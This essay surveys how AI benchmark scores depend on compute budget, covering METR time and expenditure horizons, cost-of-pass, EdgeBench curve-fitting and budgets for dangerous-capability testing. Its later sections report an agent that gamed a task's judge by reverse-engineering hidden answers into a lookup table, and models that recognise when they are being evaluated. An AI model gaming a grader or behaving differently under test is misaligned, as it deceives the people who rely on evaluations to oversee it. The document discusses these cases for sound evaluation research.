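Most evaluations report the score at a fixed budget. METR considers this good enough when curves flatten early, because any reasonable budget then gives the same result. For models A and B, the score is accurate at the chosen budget but doesn't show how they perform at other budgets.

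Ranking models by their plateau scores still depends on a choice of budget, because testers stop where extra compute adds less than some minimum, and they have to choose the minimum and its units. If the gain is measured per tenfold increase in budget, as in AISI's experiment, A and B never flatten before they reach 100%, so neither has a plateau score. Both have one if the gain is measured per million tokens, because after t million tokens, the next million adds about 8.7/t points for A and 4.3/t for B. With a minimum of one point per million tokens, A stops at 8.7 million tokens and B at 4.3 million, which puts B ahead. With a minimum of a tenth of a point, both run ten times as long, which puts A ahead.

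The cost of reaching a fixed score is a useful measure for someone with a standard to meet. A is cheaper for any target above 46% and B for any target below it. The measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches the target. That is a serious gap if, as METR suspects, the main gain from new models is that they reach scores their predecessors could hardly have reached at any price.

Gain per tenfold increase is the only summary in the table that always ranks the same model first, but it doesn't account for how high the curve is. Suppose a model C scores 10% with 1 million tokens and gains 22 points per tenfold increase. C would rank first on this measure, even though it scores below A at every budget until A reaches 100%. If the curve bends, the gain also depends on where it is measured. For tasks without a maximum score, such as making a program faster, METR suggests that a power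 law may fit better. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in score for each 1% change in spending, would then be constant.

Score net of cost needs no common budget, because each model gets the budget that suits it best. METR's general version uses any function that weighs score against spending. The simplest is

net score = s(x) − x/v

where s(x) is the score after spending x dollars on a task and v is the dollar value of one percentage point. If a solved task is worth $1,000, a point is worth $10. The best plan for A is then to spend $87 and score 63%, and subtracting 8.7 points for the cost leaves 54. For B it is to spend $43 and score 51%, which leaves 47. If a solved task is worth only $100, both models should spend a tenth as much, and B wins. The ranking changes at about $200 per solved task.

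Reviewers already write about expensive models in a similar way. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks and called Claude Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". They add that Fable's price is already not justified for many tasks. A net score would show how much a task must be worth to justify that price.

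It has to assume a value for each point, though, and some points may be worth more than others. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because users no longer have to check the work of a completely reliable model. A buyer can choose the right values for one job, but a public leaderboard serves thousands of buyers who would choose different ones.

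### Time horizons

Other measures use people as the yardstick. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives a model six runs at each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β)

Here h is the time a person needs for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading H as the time a model can work alone. H measures task difficulty, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

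The time horizon formula doesn't include a budget, but each run has token and time limits. In its original paper, METR set the token limits high enough for success rates to plateau. The time horizon is therefore a plateau score converted into hours, and it has the same weakness when there is no plateau. For example, AISI's cyber horizons grew sevenfold with a larger budget.

The measure also fails when a model succeeds more than half the time on even the longest tasks, because its curve then never falls to 50% within the data. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had a similar problem. According to METR's review, it kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its cyber tasks partly because it couldn't calculate horizons without one. The cap also made the models look weaker than they were.

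METR has since added harder tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and others depend on judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. A model's horizon on programs with automatic tests is weak evidence of how well it does work of that kind.

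Hours are also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in the human task times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%. It could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%, so a 25% difference between two models' measured horizons may not reflect a real difference.

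### The expenditure horizon

METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026 for tasks on which both people and agents keep improving as they spend more. It compares the whole curve of an agent, s_A, with the whole curve of a person, s_H:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Beyond that budget, people achieve more than agents for the same money. The curves cross because agents tend to do well on small budgets and then run out of ideas. METR compares such an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low apples. The agent picks those quickly, and running it a second time doesn't help because they are already gone.

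In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR ran six models for up to five days and about $10,000 each. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR timed their final programs again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, and would have rejected some of the rest as tricks that worked only for this exact target.

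METR also tried a lower and a higher price for human work than its main estimate of $2,500 per 1% improvement.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The ranking reverses in the first row, though METR describes it as roughly preserved, which means that the two agents' curves cross. GPT-5.5 was ahead at $160, having made training 0.16% faster, but Opus 4.8 was ahead at $3,300, with a speedup of about 1.3%. The early difference is a few hundredths of a percent, small enough to be timing noise, so this is only weak evidence of a real crossing. The reversal does show that the assumed price of human work determines which part of an agent's curve the measure uses. The $14,400 figure is more than METR planned to spend on a run, so it probably relies on extending the curve.

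Whether A or B has the longer horizon also depends on what a person would charge for the task. If a person would charge $200 to complete it, and $100 for a 50% chance of completing it, A's horizon is $133 and B's is $111. If the person would charge $20 to complete it, and half that for a 50% chance, B's horizon is slightly longer, at $8.90 against A's $8.50.

The horizon can also exaggerate how much better one model is. At the $200 rate, a sensible buyer would stop after spending $17 on A or $9 on B. A person would charge $98 for the work A has done by then, and $89 for B's. The buyer saves about $80 either way, although A's horizon is 20% longer. METR defines this saving as a separate measure and thinks it reflects economic value somewhat better, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

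The expenditure horizon is infinite for an agent that beats people at every budget. It is also unstable when the human and agent curves have similar slopes, because a small error then moves the crossing a long way. METR expects the first problem to arise as agents improve. The ratio of the human's cost to the agent's for the same score remains usable in that case. At a score of 50%, the $200 person would cost 5 times as much as A and about 3 times as much as B.

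The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the omission of human–AI teams the study's largest limitation, since most researchers use AI as a tool. It also notes that METR tested none of the models released just before the study appeared or soon after, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The dollar figures are therefore out of date, but the method still applies.

### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, ask what a correct answer costs if the user simply tries again after each failure. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, the user needs 1/R attempts on average, so

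cost-of-pass = C / R

If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues keep it finite by letting a human expert take over any problem where the expert is cheaper.

With that fallback, the ranking of models from 2024 and early 2025 depended on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama 3.1 8B. On the 2024 AIME, o1 brought the expected cost down to $2.85 per problem, compared with $15.33 for the Llama model. The gains from majority voting rarely justified its extra cost.

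Cost-of-pass still depends on the budget for each attempt. Model A costs $2 per attempt at 1 million tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, or $6.67 per success. At 10 million tokens it costs $20 and succeeds half the time, or $40 per success. On these figures, many short attempts are cheaper than fewer long ones, but only if every failed task has the same chance of succeeding next time. If A always solves the same 30% of tasks and never the others, its cost-of-pass at the smaller budget is $2 for the tasks it can solve and infinite for the rest.

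Real models fall between these extremes. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Testers therefore need to calculate cost-of-pass for each problem, as Erol and colleagues do, before averaging. The formula also leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer, which is small for a program with good tests but, for a legal opinion, may exceed the model's fee.

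### How often do real rankings reverse?

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (August 2026) looked directly for crossing curves in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*. They gave four open-weight models 2,017 questions at seven token limits between 64 and 4,096. The table shows the best model at each of the four limits for which they report statistical tests. An asterisk means that the model's lead over the second-best model is significant at the 5% level.

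| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9%* |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3%* | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4%* | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Llama 3.1 8B, 7.1% | Llama 3.1 8B, 21.2%* | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

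The leader changes four times. The change on GSM8K is unlikely to be chance, since both the old and the new leader had clear leads. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS's final lead could be chance, and on GPQA Diamond its final lead is two questions out of 198.

The paper's rankings reversed because an answer that hit the token limit before it was finished counted as wrong, so a model that wrote at length lost to a terse one. On GPQA Diamond, the top model at 512 tokens scored 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen3 32B, the fourth model, had still not finished 59.7% of those questions at 4,096 tokens. On the MATH-500 questions that all four models finished, Qwen3 came first.

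Guedes de Souza and Panisson argue that both ways of scoring are legitimate, and they are right for a product with a hard limit on response length. They also checked their results on questions that every model finished. But the checks they describe compare models only at 4,096 tokens, so they can't rule out that cut-off answers are the only reason the order changes between budgets.

The paper also reports 1,193 cases in which a model finished a correct answer at a low limit and a wrong one at a higher limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson call this overthinking, but a likelier explanation is small variations between runs, or between the several companies that hosted two of the models. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, and the prompts they print never mention the limit, so a model should write the same text whatever the limit is, and an answer it has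 already finished should not change.

The study therefore establishes that rankings can reverse when token limits are tight enough to cut answers off. The largest limit it tested is about 2,400 times smaller than the 10 million tokens at which B beats A. The evidence for leading models is thinner and consists of cases such as o1 and o1-preview switching order on GPQA Diamond or the doubtful crossing on NanoGPT. Nobody has published enough complete curves to estimate how common reversals are at large budgets.

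### Telling the model its budget

Brown's alternative to publishing a whole curve is for the benchmark to set a budget and tell the model what it is. The model can then plan for that budget, as a student plans differently for a three-hour exam than for a thirty-minute one.

A model that knows its token limit may also adapt its approach to it. Given 1 million tokens to repair a program, it might find the most likely fault, patch it and submit. Given 100 million, it might spend the first 5 million reading the code and writing tests before it has anything to submit. A tester who checked the longer run at 1 million tokens would record a failure, even though the model could have succeeded by then if it had known that was its limit.

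Let s(x, b) be the score after spending x when the model expects a budget of b. One long run with a limit of L gives s(x, L) at every point, while separate runs with announced limits give s(x, x). The two agree when x equals L, but at smaller budgets a model that plans well should do better in the separate runs. Its curve from a single long run is then too low at those budgets and too steep overall, so it exaggerates the benefit of extra compute. This can also change where two models' curves cross. If knowing the limit raised model A's score at 10 million tokens from 50% to 56% and left model B's unchanged, A could lead at a budget where the single long runs put B ahead.

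In its review, METR accepts that the two methods are comparable only if a run depends on its past and not on what the model expects to happen later. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says the size of the effect is unclear. METR's NanoGPT curves come from single long runs, in which the scaffold urged agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished too early. An agent told to stop after $160 might have achieved more than GPT-5.5 did in the first $160 of a run meant to cost $10,000.

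Separate runs at each budget use more tokens than a single long run. Testing at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens takes up to 111 million tokens per attempt, only 11% more than one run of 100 million. Ten budgets spaced evenly from 10 to 100 million would take up to 550 million.

Candidates in an examination can also divide their time between questions, but a model can't shift tokens between tasks when each has its own limit. Suppose one task needs 1 million tokens and another needs 15 million. With a limit of 10 million each, the model can solve only the first. With a shared limit of 20 million, it can solve both and have 4 million left. METR treats these as different tests even when the average budget is the same. A shared limit rewards a model for judging which tasks deserve more effort. That skill is useful to a customer, but rewarding it makes it harder to tell whether the model is good at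 the tasks or good at budgeting.

### Is every budget arbitrary?

There are endlessly many budgets to choose from, so some readers of Brown's essay objected that any choice is arbitrary. But the ranking changes only where two curves cross, so there are far fewer rankings than budgets. A and B have only two, one on each side of 32 million tokens. If curves are straight on a logarithmic axis, each pair crosses at most once, so ten models have at most 45 crossings, and many of those will fall at budgets too small or too large for anyone to use. A journalist could report that B is better up to about 32 million tokens and A is better beyond that.

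Results at a few widely spaced budgets give most of this information. B scores higher at 1 and 10 million tokens and A scores higher at 100 million, so the curves must cross between 10 and 100 million. Curves that bend could cross twice between neighbouring budgets without the scores showing it, but the models would have to stay fairly close together throughout that range, so a buyer would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

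Averaging the score over a range of budgets still requires choosing the range, which can change which model ranks higher. For a straight curve on a logarithmic axis, the average from 1 million to 100 million tokens is the score at 10 million, which favours B. The average from 10 million to 1 billion is the score at 100 million, which favours A.

The objection is stronger when developers choose the budget themselves. B's developer can publish results at 10 million tokens and A's at 100 million, and each can truthfully claim to have the better model. A benchmark organiser can prevent this by announcing the budgets before anyone has seen the scores, and can base them on something outside the test. METR calls it a natural choice to give an agent a budget equal to the cost of paying the person it is compared with. For a task that takes an engineer two hours at $150 an hour, the budget would be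 $300, and at that level A scores 74% and B scores 60%.

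## Estimating expensive performance from cheap runs

If test budgets match the cost of human work, one attempt at a project that would take a team of engineers a year could cost millions of dollars, and nobody can afford that for every model and task. Brown therefore proposes that testers measure performance at low budgets and extrapolate to higher ones, stating how uncertain the estimates are.

Evaluators are short of time as well as money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one rate-limited connection with other testers and reach its usage caps before finishing a large test.

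### Straight lines and S-curves

The simplest projection extends a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Model A, the invented model that scores 30% with 1 million tokens and gains 20 points from each tenfold increase, would reach 100% at about 3.2 billion tokens. Its real curve would have to flatten before then, but the line doesn't show where.

An S-curve has a ceiling built in. One common version is the log-sigmoid:

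S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time or compute at which the model reaches half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. When β is 1, a model that reaches half its ceiling after one hour reaches two-thirds after two hours and four-fifths after four. A smaller β spreads the same rise over a wider range of time or compute.

Near its midpoint, the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis. A tester who stops there has scores that fit many different ceilings.

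### Twelve hours on 134 tasks

The most detailed study of such a curve is *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner. Its 134 tasks include proving theorems in Lean, reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal and playing computer games. An agent can submit its work repeatedly, and a hidden judge returns a score or other feedback. ByteDance ran five models on each task three times, for 12 hours each time. For each point in time, it then averaged each model's best score so far across its 402 runs.

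The log-sigmoid fits these averages closely. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when a curve passes through every point, was at least 0.997 for all five models. The table shows the fitted parameters and the scores they imply. At 12 hours, the implied scores are within 0.6 points of the measured ones.

| Model | Ceiling | β | Midpoint (hours) | 1 hour | 12 hours | 360 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
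| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 0.93 | 0.8 | 30% | 51% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.9 | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 0.49 | 1.2 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63% | 0.44 | 4.8 | 21% | 38% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34% | 0.93 | 0.9 | 18% | 31% | 34% |

GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the highest ceiling but is 13 points behind Opus 4.8 at 12 hours. On the fitted curves, it would catch up after about 360 hours, 30 times as long as the runs used for the fit. The published parameters have only one or two significant digits, so rounding alone could put the crossing anywhere from about 250 to 540 hours.

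The choice of curve matters even more. GLM-5.1 gained 4.4 points between hours 2 and 4, 4.5 between hours 4 and 8, and 4.5 between hours 6 and 12. Each doubling of time added nearly the same amount, so the curve had hardly begun to flatten. The 63% ceiling comes mostly from the formula's assumption that the upper half of the S-curve mirrors the lower half.

The next table compares three curves for GLM-5.1 with the averages that ByteDance published for hours 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The third curve is an alternative log-sigmoid with a midpoint of 1.75 hours and a β of 0.56.

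| Curve | Largest error (points) | Score at 360 hours | Catches Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis | 0.3 | 59% | After about 180 hours |
| ByteDance's log-sigmoid, ceiling 63% | 0.5 | 55% | After about 360 hours |
| Alternative log-sigmoid, ceiling 50% | 0.4 | 48% | Never |

All three describe the 12 hours well, but they differ by 11 points at 360 hours. ByteDance warns that its ceiling applies only to the period it fitted, because longer runs may make new approaches possible.

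The crossing also depends on the scaffold. Opus 4.8 had a context window of a million tokens, while GLM-5.1's scaffold condensed its history at 200,000. On a subset of 42 tasks, giving Opus the smaller window lowered its 12-hour score by 4.4 points. If Opus lost as much on the whole benchmark, GLM-5.1's fitted curve would cross Opus's after roughly 100 hours.

### How far ByteDance tested its forecasts

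ByteDance fitted the curves to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of each 12-hour run, with a typical error below one point for every model. But the forecast covers less than one doubling of time, and the averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line through the averages at hours 4 and 6 would have predicted every model's 12-hour average to within 1.5 points. Accuracy over such a short range is weak evidence for a projection to 360 hours.

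GPT-5.4's performance differed from the forecast, and ByteDance suggests that service interruptions in the second half of the runs may be part of the reason. ByteDance considers such interruptions a legitimate part of the test because real users face them too, but they make a forecast of the model's ability harder to check.

In longer runs, four models worked for 28 hours on 80 tasks, and two worked for 72 hours on 18 tasks. The same formula fits these runs with an R² of at least 0.993, but ByteDance fitted it to the complete runs and did not report predictions from the first 12 hours.

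A close fit is also weak evidence for choosing one S-curve over another. ByteDance compared the log-sigmoid with three other S-curves, and their typical errors ranged only from 0.390 to 0.404 points. A straight line did clearly worse overall, at 0.717 points. Because the S-curves' errors were so similar, ByteDance chose the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons.

Its theory divides a task into many small pieces, some of which the agent has solved. Solved pieces help with their neighbours, so progress is slow when the agent has solved very few, fastest around the middle, and slow again when few remain. If x is the share of the attainable score the agent has reached,

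dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x)

which gives the log-sigmoid. Time enters as a logarithm because each step up in difficulty is assumed to multiply the amount of searching. For a benchmark average to follow a single curve of this kind, the tasks also need similar midpoints and speeds. ByteDance acknowledges that if they don't, the fitted midpoint and slope depend on how long the runs lasted.

The smooth curve describes an average, and individual tasks can look very different. In one GPT-5.5 run on the gravitational-wave task, only 27 of 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came between hours 4 and 5, when an improvement to one part of the agent's analysis added about 7 points to the total. A projection from the first four hours could easily have missed it. For the same reason, predicting whether a model can carry out one particular attack is harder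 than predicting its average performance.

EdgeBench measures how agents learn from their surroundings over elapsed time. That time includes running experiments, waiting for the judge and service failures, so the curves don't show how performance changes when a model spends more tokens thinking about a single question.

### Beyond the compute used in training

A curve may also change direction at a point that outside testers can't see. Tillman places that point near the largest amount of compute a model regularly used per task in training. He calls this amount N and defines it so that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of the training compute. Without the 99% threshold, one enormous training task would raise N even though the model had learned little from it.

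Early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, in Tillman's view, improved with more compute only up to about N. A model that continues to improve beyond N has what he calls compute extrapolation, which he measures in two ways. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the number p in

score at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

where C is an amount of compute above N, and f is a curve fitted to the results below N and then extended. A slope of 1 means that the model does exactly as well as the extended curve predicts, and a slope of 0 means that it stops improving at N.

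Suppose N is 10 million tokens for model A, and its straight line passes through 50% at N and 70% at 100 million tokens. If a tester runs the model at 100 million tokens and measures 60%, it has gained 10 points instead of 20, so its slope is 0.5. If it then stops improving at 200 million tokens, which is 20 times N, its ceiling is 20.

Two models can therefore have identical curves up to 10 million tokens but score 50% and 70% at 100 million. Fitting the cheap runs more carefully won't distinguish them. The tester needs some runs above N, and developers don't usually tell outsiders where N is.

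Tillman thinks that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. AISI's cybersecurity findings fit this account. Many older models had levelled off quickly, but in work with Irregular, AISI found that models since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typically used in tests. Because that baseline isn't N, the finding doesn't give Tillman's slope or ceiling. But anyone who had projected the newer models' performance from the older models' curves would have underestimated it.

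For many tasks, Tillman predicts a ceiling of 1,000 to 1 million times N, or no ceiling at all. He expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily recognise partial progress. He also expects the slope to fall as compute rises far above N.

### Projecting from many short attempts

Projections are easier to check for pass@k, because researchers can sample thousands of short answers. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, drawn from programming contests, competition mathematics and a set of harmful requests. They made projections using between 10 and 1,000 samples and compared them with results from the full records.

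The usual methods made large errors at large k. One, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of both quantities, often predicted success rates above 100%. Another, which estimates how difficulty varies between problems, consistently underestimated success. Errors shrank as the number of samples grew. Kazdan and colleagues recommend a different model of difficulty and a sampling method that adapts as results come in.

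*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that better curve-fitting can't remove all the uncertainty. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each problem and solves half of them. Its pass@10 is 99.9% if it has a 50% chance on every problem, but still 50% if it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish the two cases, but adding more problems would not.

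If p is a problem's chance of success per attempt, n attempts at each problem can only be used to estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across problems, while pass@k for a larger k also depends on the averages of higher powers. This matters most when successes are rare. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts will show no success in ten attempts 99% of the time, yet the model will almost certainly solve it at least once in 10,000. The paper recommends publishing a forecast alongside the full range of extrapolations consistent with the data, which would be one way to state the uncertainty Brown asks for.

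Separate short runs are also a poor way to estimate the score of one long run. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in a continuous 12-hour run. The best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1, about 7 points lower, because each one started without the files and experience of the others.

At larger budgets, projections can instead be too high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points from each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best solution is ten times as likely to come from the larger set of attempts as from the smaller. The agents' solutions kept improving, but their gains per tenfold increase peaked and then fell. By the largest budgets,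 every system was gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase in the combined results. A projection from the steepest part of those curves would have overestimated later performance.

*FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events for agents to forecast, contains a smaller example. GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose to "high", but did not improve further at "xhigh". Extending the trend from the lower settings would therefore have overestimated its accuracy at "xhigh".

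### Borrowing another model's curve

A tester who has only run a new model on a small token budget could assume that the model will gain as much from extra compute as earlier models did. AISI's cyber time horizons give this method some support. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, or sixfold. Applying the same factor to the best models, whose horizon was about 2 hours at the smaller budget, gives 12 hours, compared with the roughly 14 hours AISI measured.

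FrontierMath is less encouraging, because the spread in gains between models in McFadyen and colleagues' results was nearly as large as the average gain. A forecast that added the average gain to each model's low-compute score would typically have been wrong by about as much as the gain it predicted.

The slope at the end of a run can also be misleading. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 still counted as improving at 30 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues judged from the shape of the models' curves that both would probably flatten soon afterwards.

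AISI is developing methods to predict performance at high budgets from low-budget runs, but lists whether this is possible as an open question. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget increases. A failure above such a budget would be better evidence that the model lacks the skill. The check can still go wrong if progress pauses and then resumes, as it did in some EdgeBench runs.

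The time a task takes a person can give a rough first estimate of how many tokens a model will need. If one-hour tasks need about 2 million tokens, AISI's power law implies that a 20-hour task needs between 16 and 40 million. AISI's 20-hour network attack, which no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens, falls within that range. But individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks.

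Attackers pose another problem for any projection. In May 2026 Tommaso Cerruti argued in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model may look safe in a limited test but become unsafe when an attacker spends more. The attacker can generate many versions of a prompt or use other models to improve an attack. A curve measured with one fixed method is little help in predicting the results of an attacker who changes methods as the budget grows.

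### An agent that runs for a year

Brown's hardest case is an agent that its developer intends to run for a year. The developer can't wait a year before releasing it, and short runs may not show how it will behave in the eleventh month. Testers can extrapolate benchmark scores from shorter runs, but harmful conduct may not appear until late in a long one.

Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once a year on average. If the risk is the same every week, 100 separate one-week runs have about an 85% chance of revealing at least one case. But if the risk arises only after six months, once the agent has accumulated notes, permissions and unfinished plans, those runs will reveal none.

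ByteDance saw a small version of this while developing EdgeBench. In a fluid-dynamics task, the judge's feedback included the size of the agent's errors. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used those errors to work out the hidden answers, then got a perfect score with a lookup table. The best submission that modelled the physics scored only 16.5%. A much shorter run would have ended before the agent had worked out the answers. ByteDance later revised or excluded the tasks where agents had found such shortcuts.

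One reply to Brown is that testing an agent on a year of work doesn't have to take a year. An agent that handles a company's invoices spends most of the year waiting for messages, and a simulator can deliver the next message as soon as the agent is ready. If the agent is active 5% of the time, a simulated year takes about 18 days. Testers can also replay past events faster than they happened.

Compression works less well for an agent that is always thinking, because there is no waiting to remove. At 41 tokens per second, the average for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, such an agent would write 1.3 billion tokens in a year. That output would cost about $65,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price, which a large laboratory could easily afford. The obstacle is the length of the run, which only faster hardware or a more efficient model would shorten.

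A simulated year must also realistically reproduce how customers, colleagues and attackers would respond to months of the agent's decisions, and early mistakes in the simulated responses will affect everything that follows. The agent may also notice that it is in a test, and a year of messages arriving without a pause could be an obvious clue. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly recognise evaluations, which makes it hard to infer how they would behave outside one.

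## At what budget should dangerous capabilities be tested?

Developers also have to choose a budget when they test whether a model could help someone break into a network or build a weapon. Setting the budget too low on a leaderboard may lead a buyer to pick the wrong model, but in a safety test it may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards that its own policy requires.

Brown's argument about safety tests has four steps:

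- Safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold.
- What a model can do depends on how much someone spends on running it.
- Evaluators usually spend less than $100 on each task, while a government could spend more than $10 million.
- A model can therefore stay below the threshold in a test and cross it in the hands of someone with more money.

Brown told No Priors that laboratories wrote many of their frameworks around the time of ChatGPT, when the problem hardly existed because GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $1. The frameworks cover what a model can do but mostly don't specify at what budget, though Brown thinks some are better than others. He didn't name a correct budget, and he declined to say whether laboratories should hold back models they can't fully test. In the abstract of his ICML talk, he asks for frameworks that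 account for "realistic high-compute use", which is narrower than testing at every imaginable budget.

### Thresholds without a price

The top cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, limits how much human help a model may have but not how much money may be spent. OpenAI says a model reaches this level, called Critical, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal.

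Read literally, the definition covers every budget, since a model that needs $5 million to break into a well-defended network can still break into it. This makes it hard to rule out a capability by testing. A success at any price shows that the model has crossed the threshold, but a model that fails with $80 might succeed on another attempt or with a larger budget.

OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the level below Critical. It wrote that early results for its next model, Astra, were too strong to rule out Critical. It matters for Brown's argument whether a laboratory must rule a capability out or only has to act when a test succeeds. The first standard gives the laboratory a reason to try larger budgets, because a failure at a small budget rules out very little, while the second makes a small budget convenient.

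A framework could deal with the problem by specifying an attacker and the attacker's budget. Evaluators can test a claim such as "A criminal group with $100,000 could not use this model to break into a hospital's network", or at least estimate from cheaper runs whether it is true. In November 2024, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, the part of a safety case in which a developer argues that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. If capability depends on spending, such an argument holds only up to a stated budget.

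### Which dangers grow with spending

Extra compute doesn't improve every dangerous skill. It clearly helps with hacking, where a model can check whether an attack worked. In AISI's hacking tests, performance was still rising at the largest budgets for most models. Brown's example of where extra compute doesn't help is a question about a fact the model never learned and can't look up.

In biology, a model can check its work on some tasks but not on others. It can't check its advice on how to handle a pathogen, much like its answers to the medical questions in HealthBench, on which scores stayed flat beyond 16,000 tokens. But some biological work happens entirely on a computer. In October 2026, AISI reported tests of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. An agent can run such a program and correct its mistakes, so a larger budget may well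 help.

A single budget for all dangerous capabilities would therefore be too small for some tests and wasteful for others. Evaluators could run a few tasks of each kind at two budgets, perhaps $10 and $1,000, and spend more only where the larger budget raises the score.

### What $100 can rule out

A budget of $100 per task is consistent with AISI's limits of about $60 per attempt on capture-the-flag tasks and $80 on its 32-step network attack. Going from $100 to $10 million is a 100,000-fold increase, which is far beyond the range of any performance curve that evaluators have measured on hacking tasks.

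But the cost per task understates what evaluators spend in total. A full round of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks can cost $21,300. For the same money, an evaluator could make three attempts at $7,100 each on the one task that comes closest to the threshold. Evaluators would learn less about the model's average ability, but a threshold concerns the hardest thing a model can do. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable.

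Attackers can spend a large budget on repeated attempts as well as on longer runs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the same ratio as cost-of-pass. Irregular argues that this measure suits hacking in particular, because an attacker can often try many targets, retry without consequences and profit from an occasional success.

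Suppose a model breaks into a network once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $80. Each success then costs $80,000 on average, which a state and some criminals can afford. An evaluator who makes only ten attempts will almost certainly see no success.

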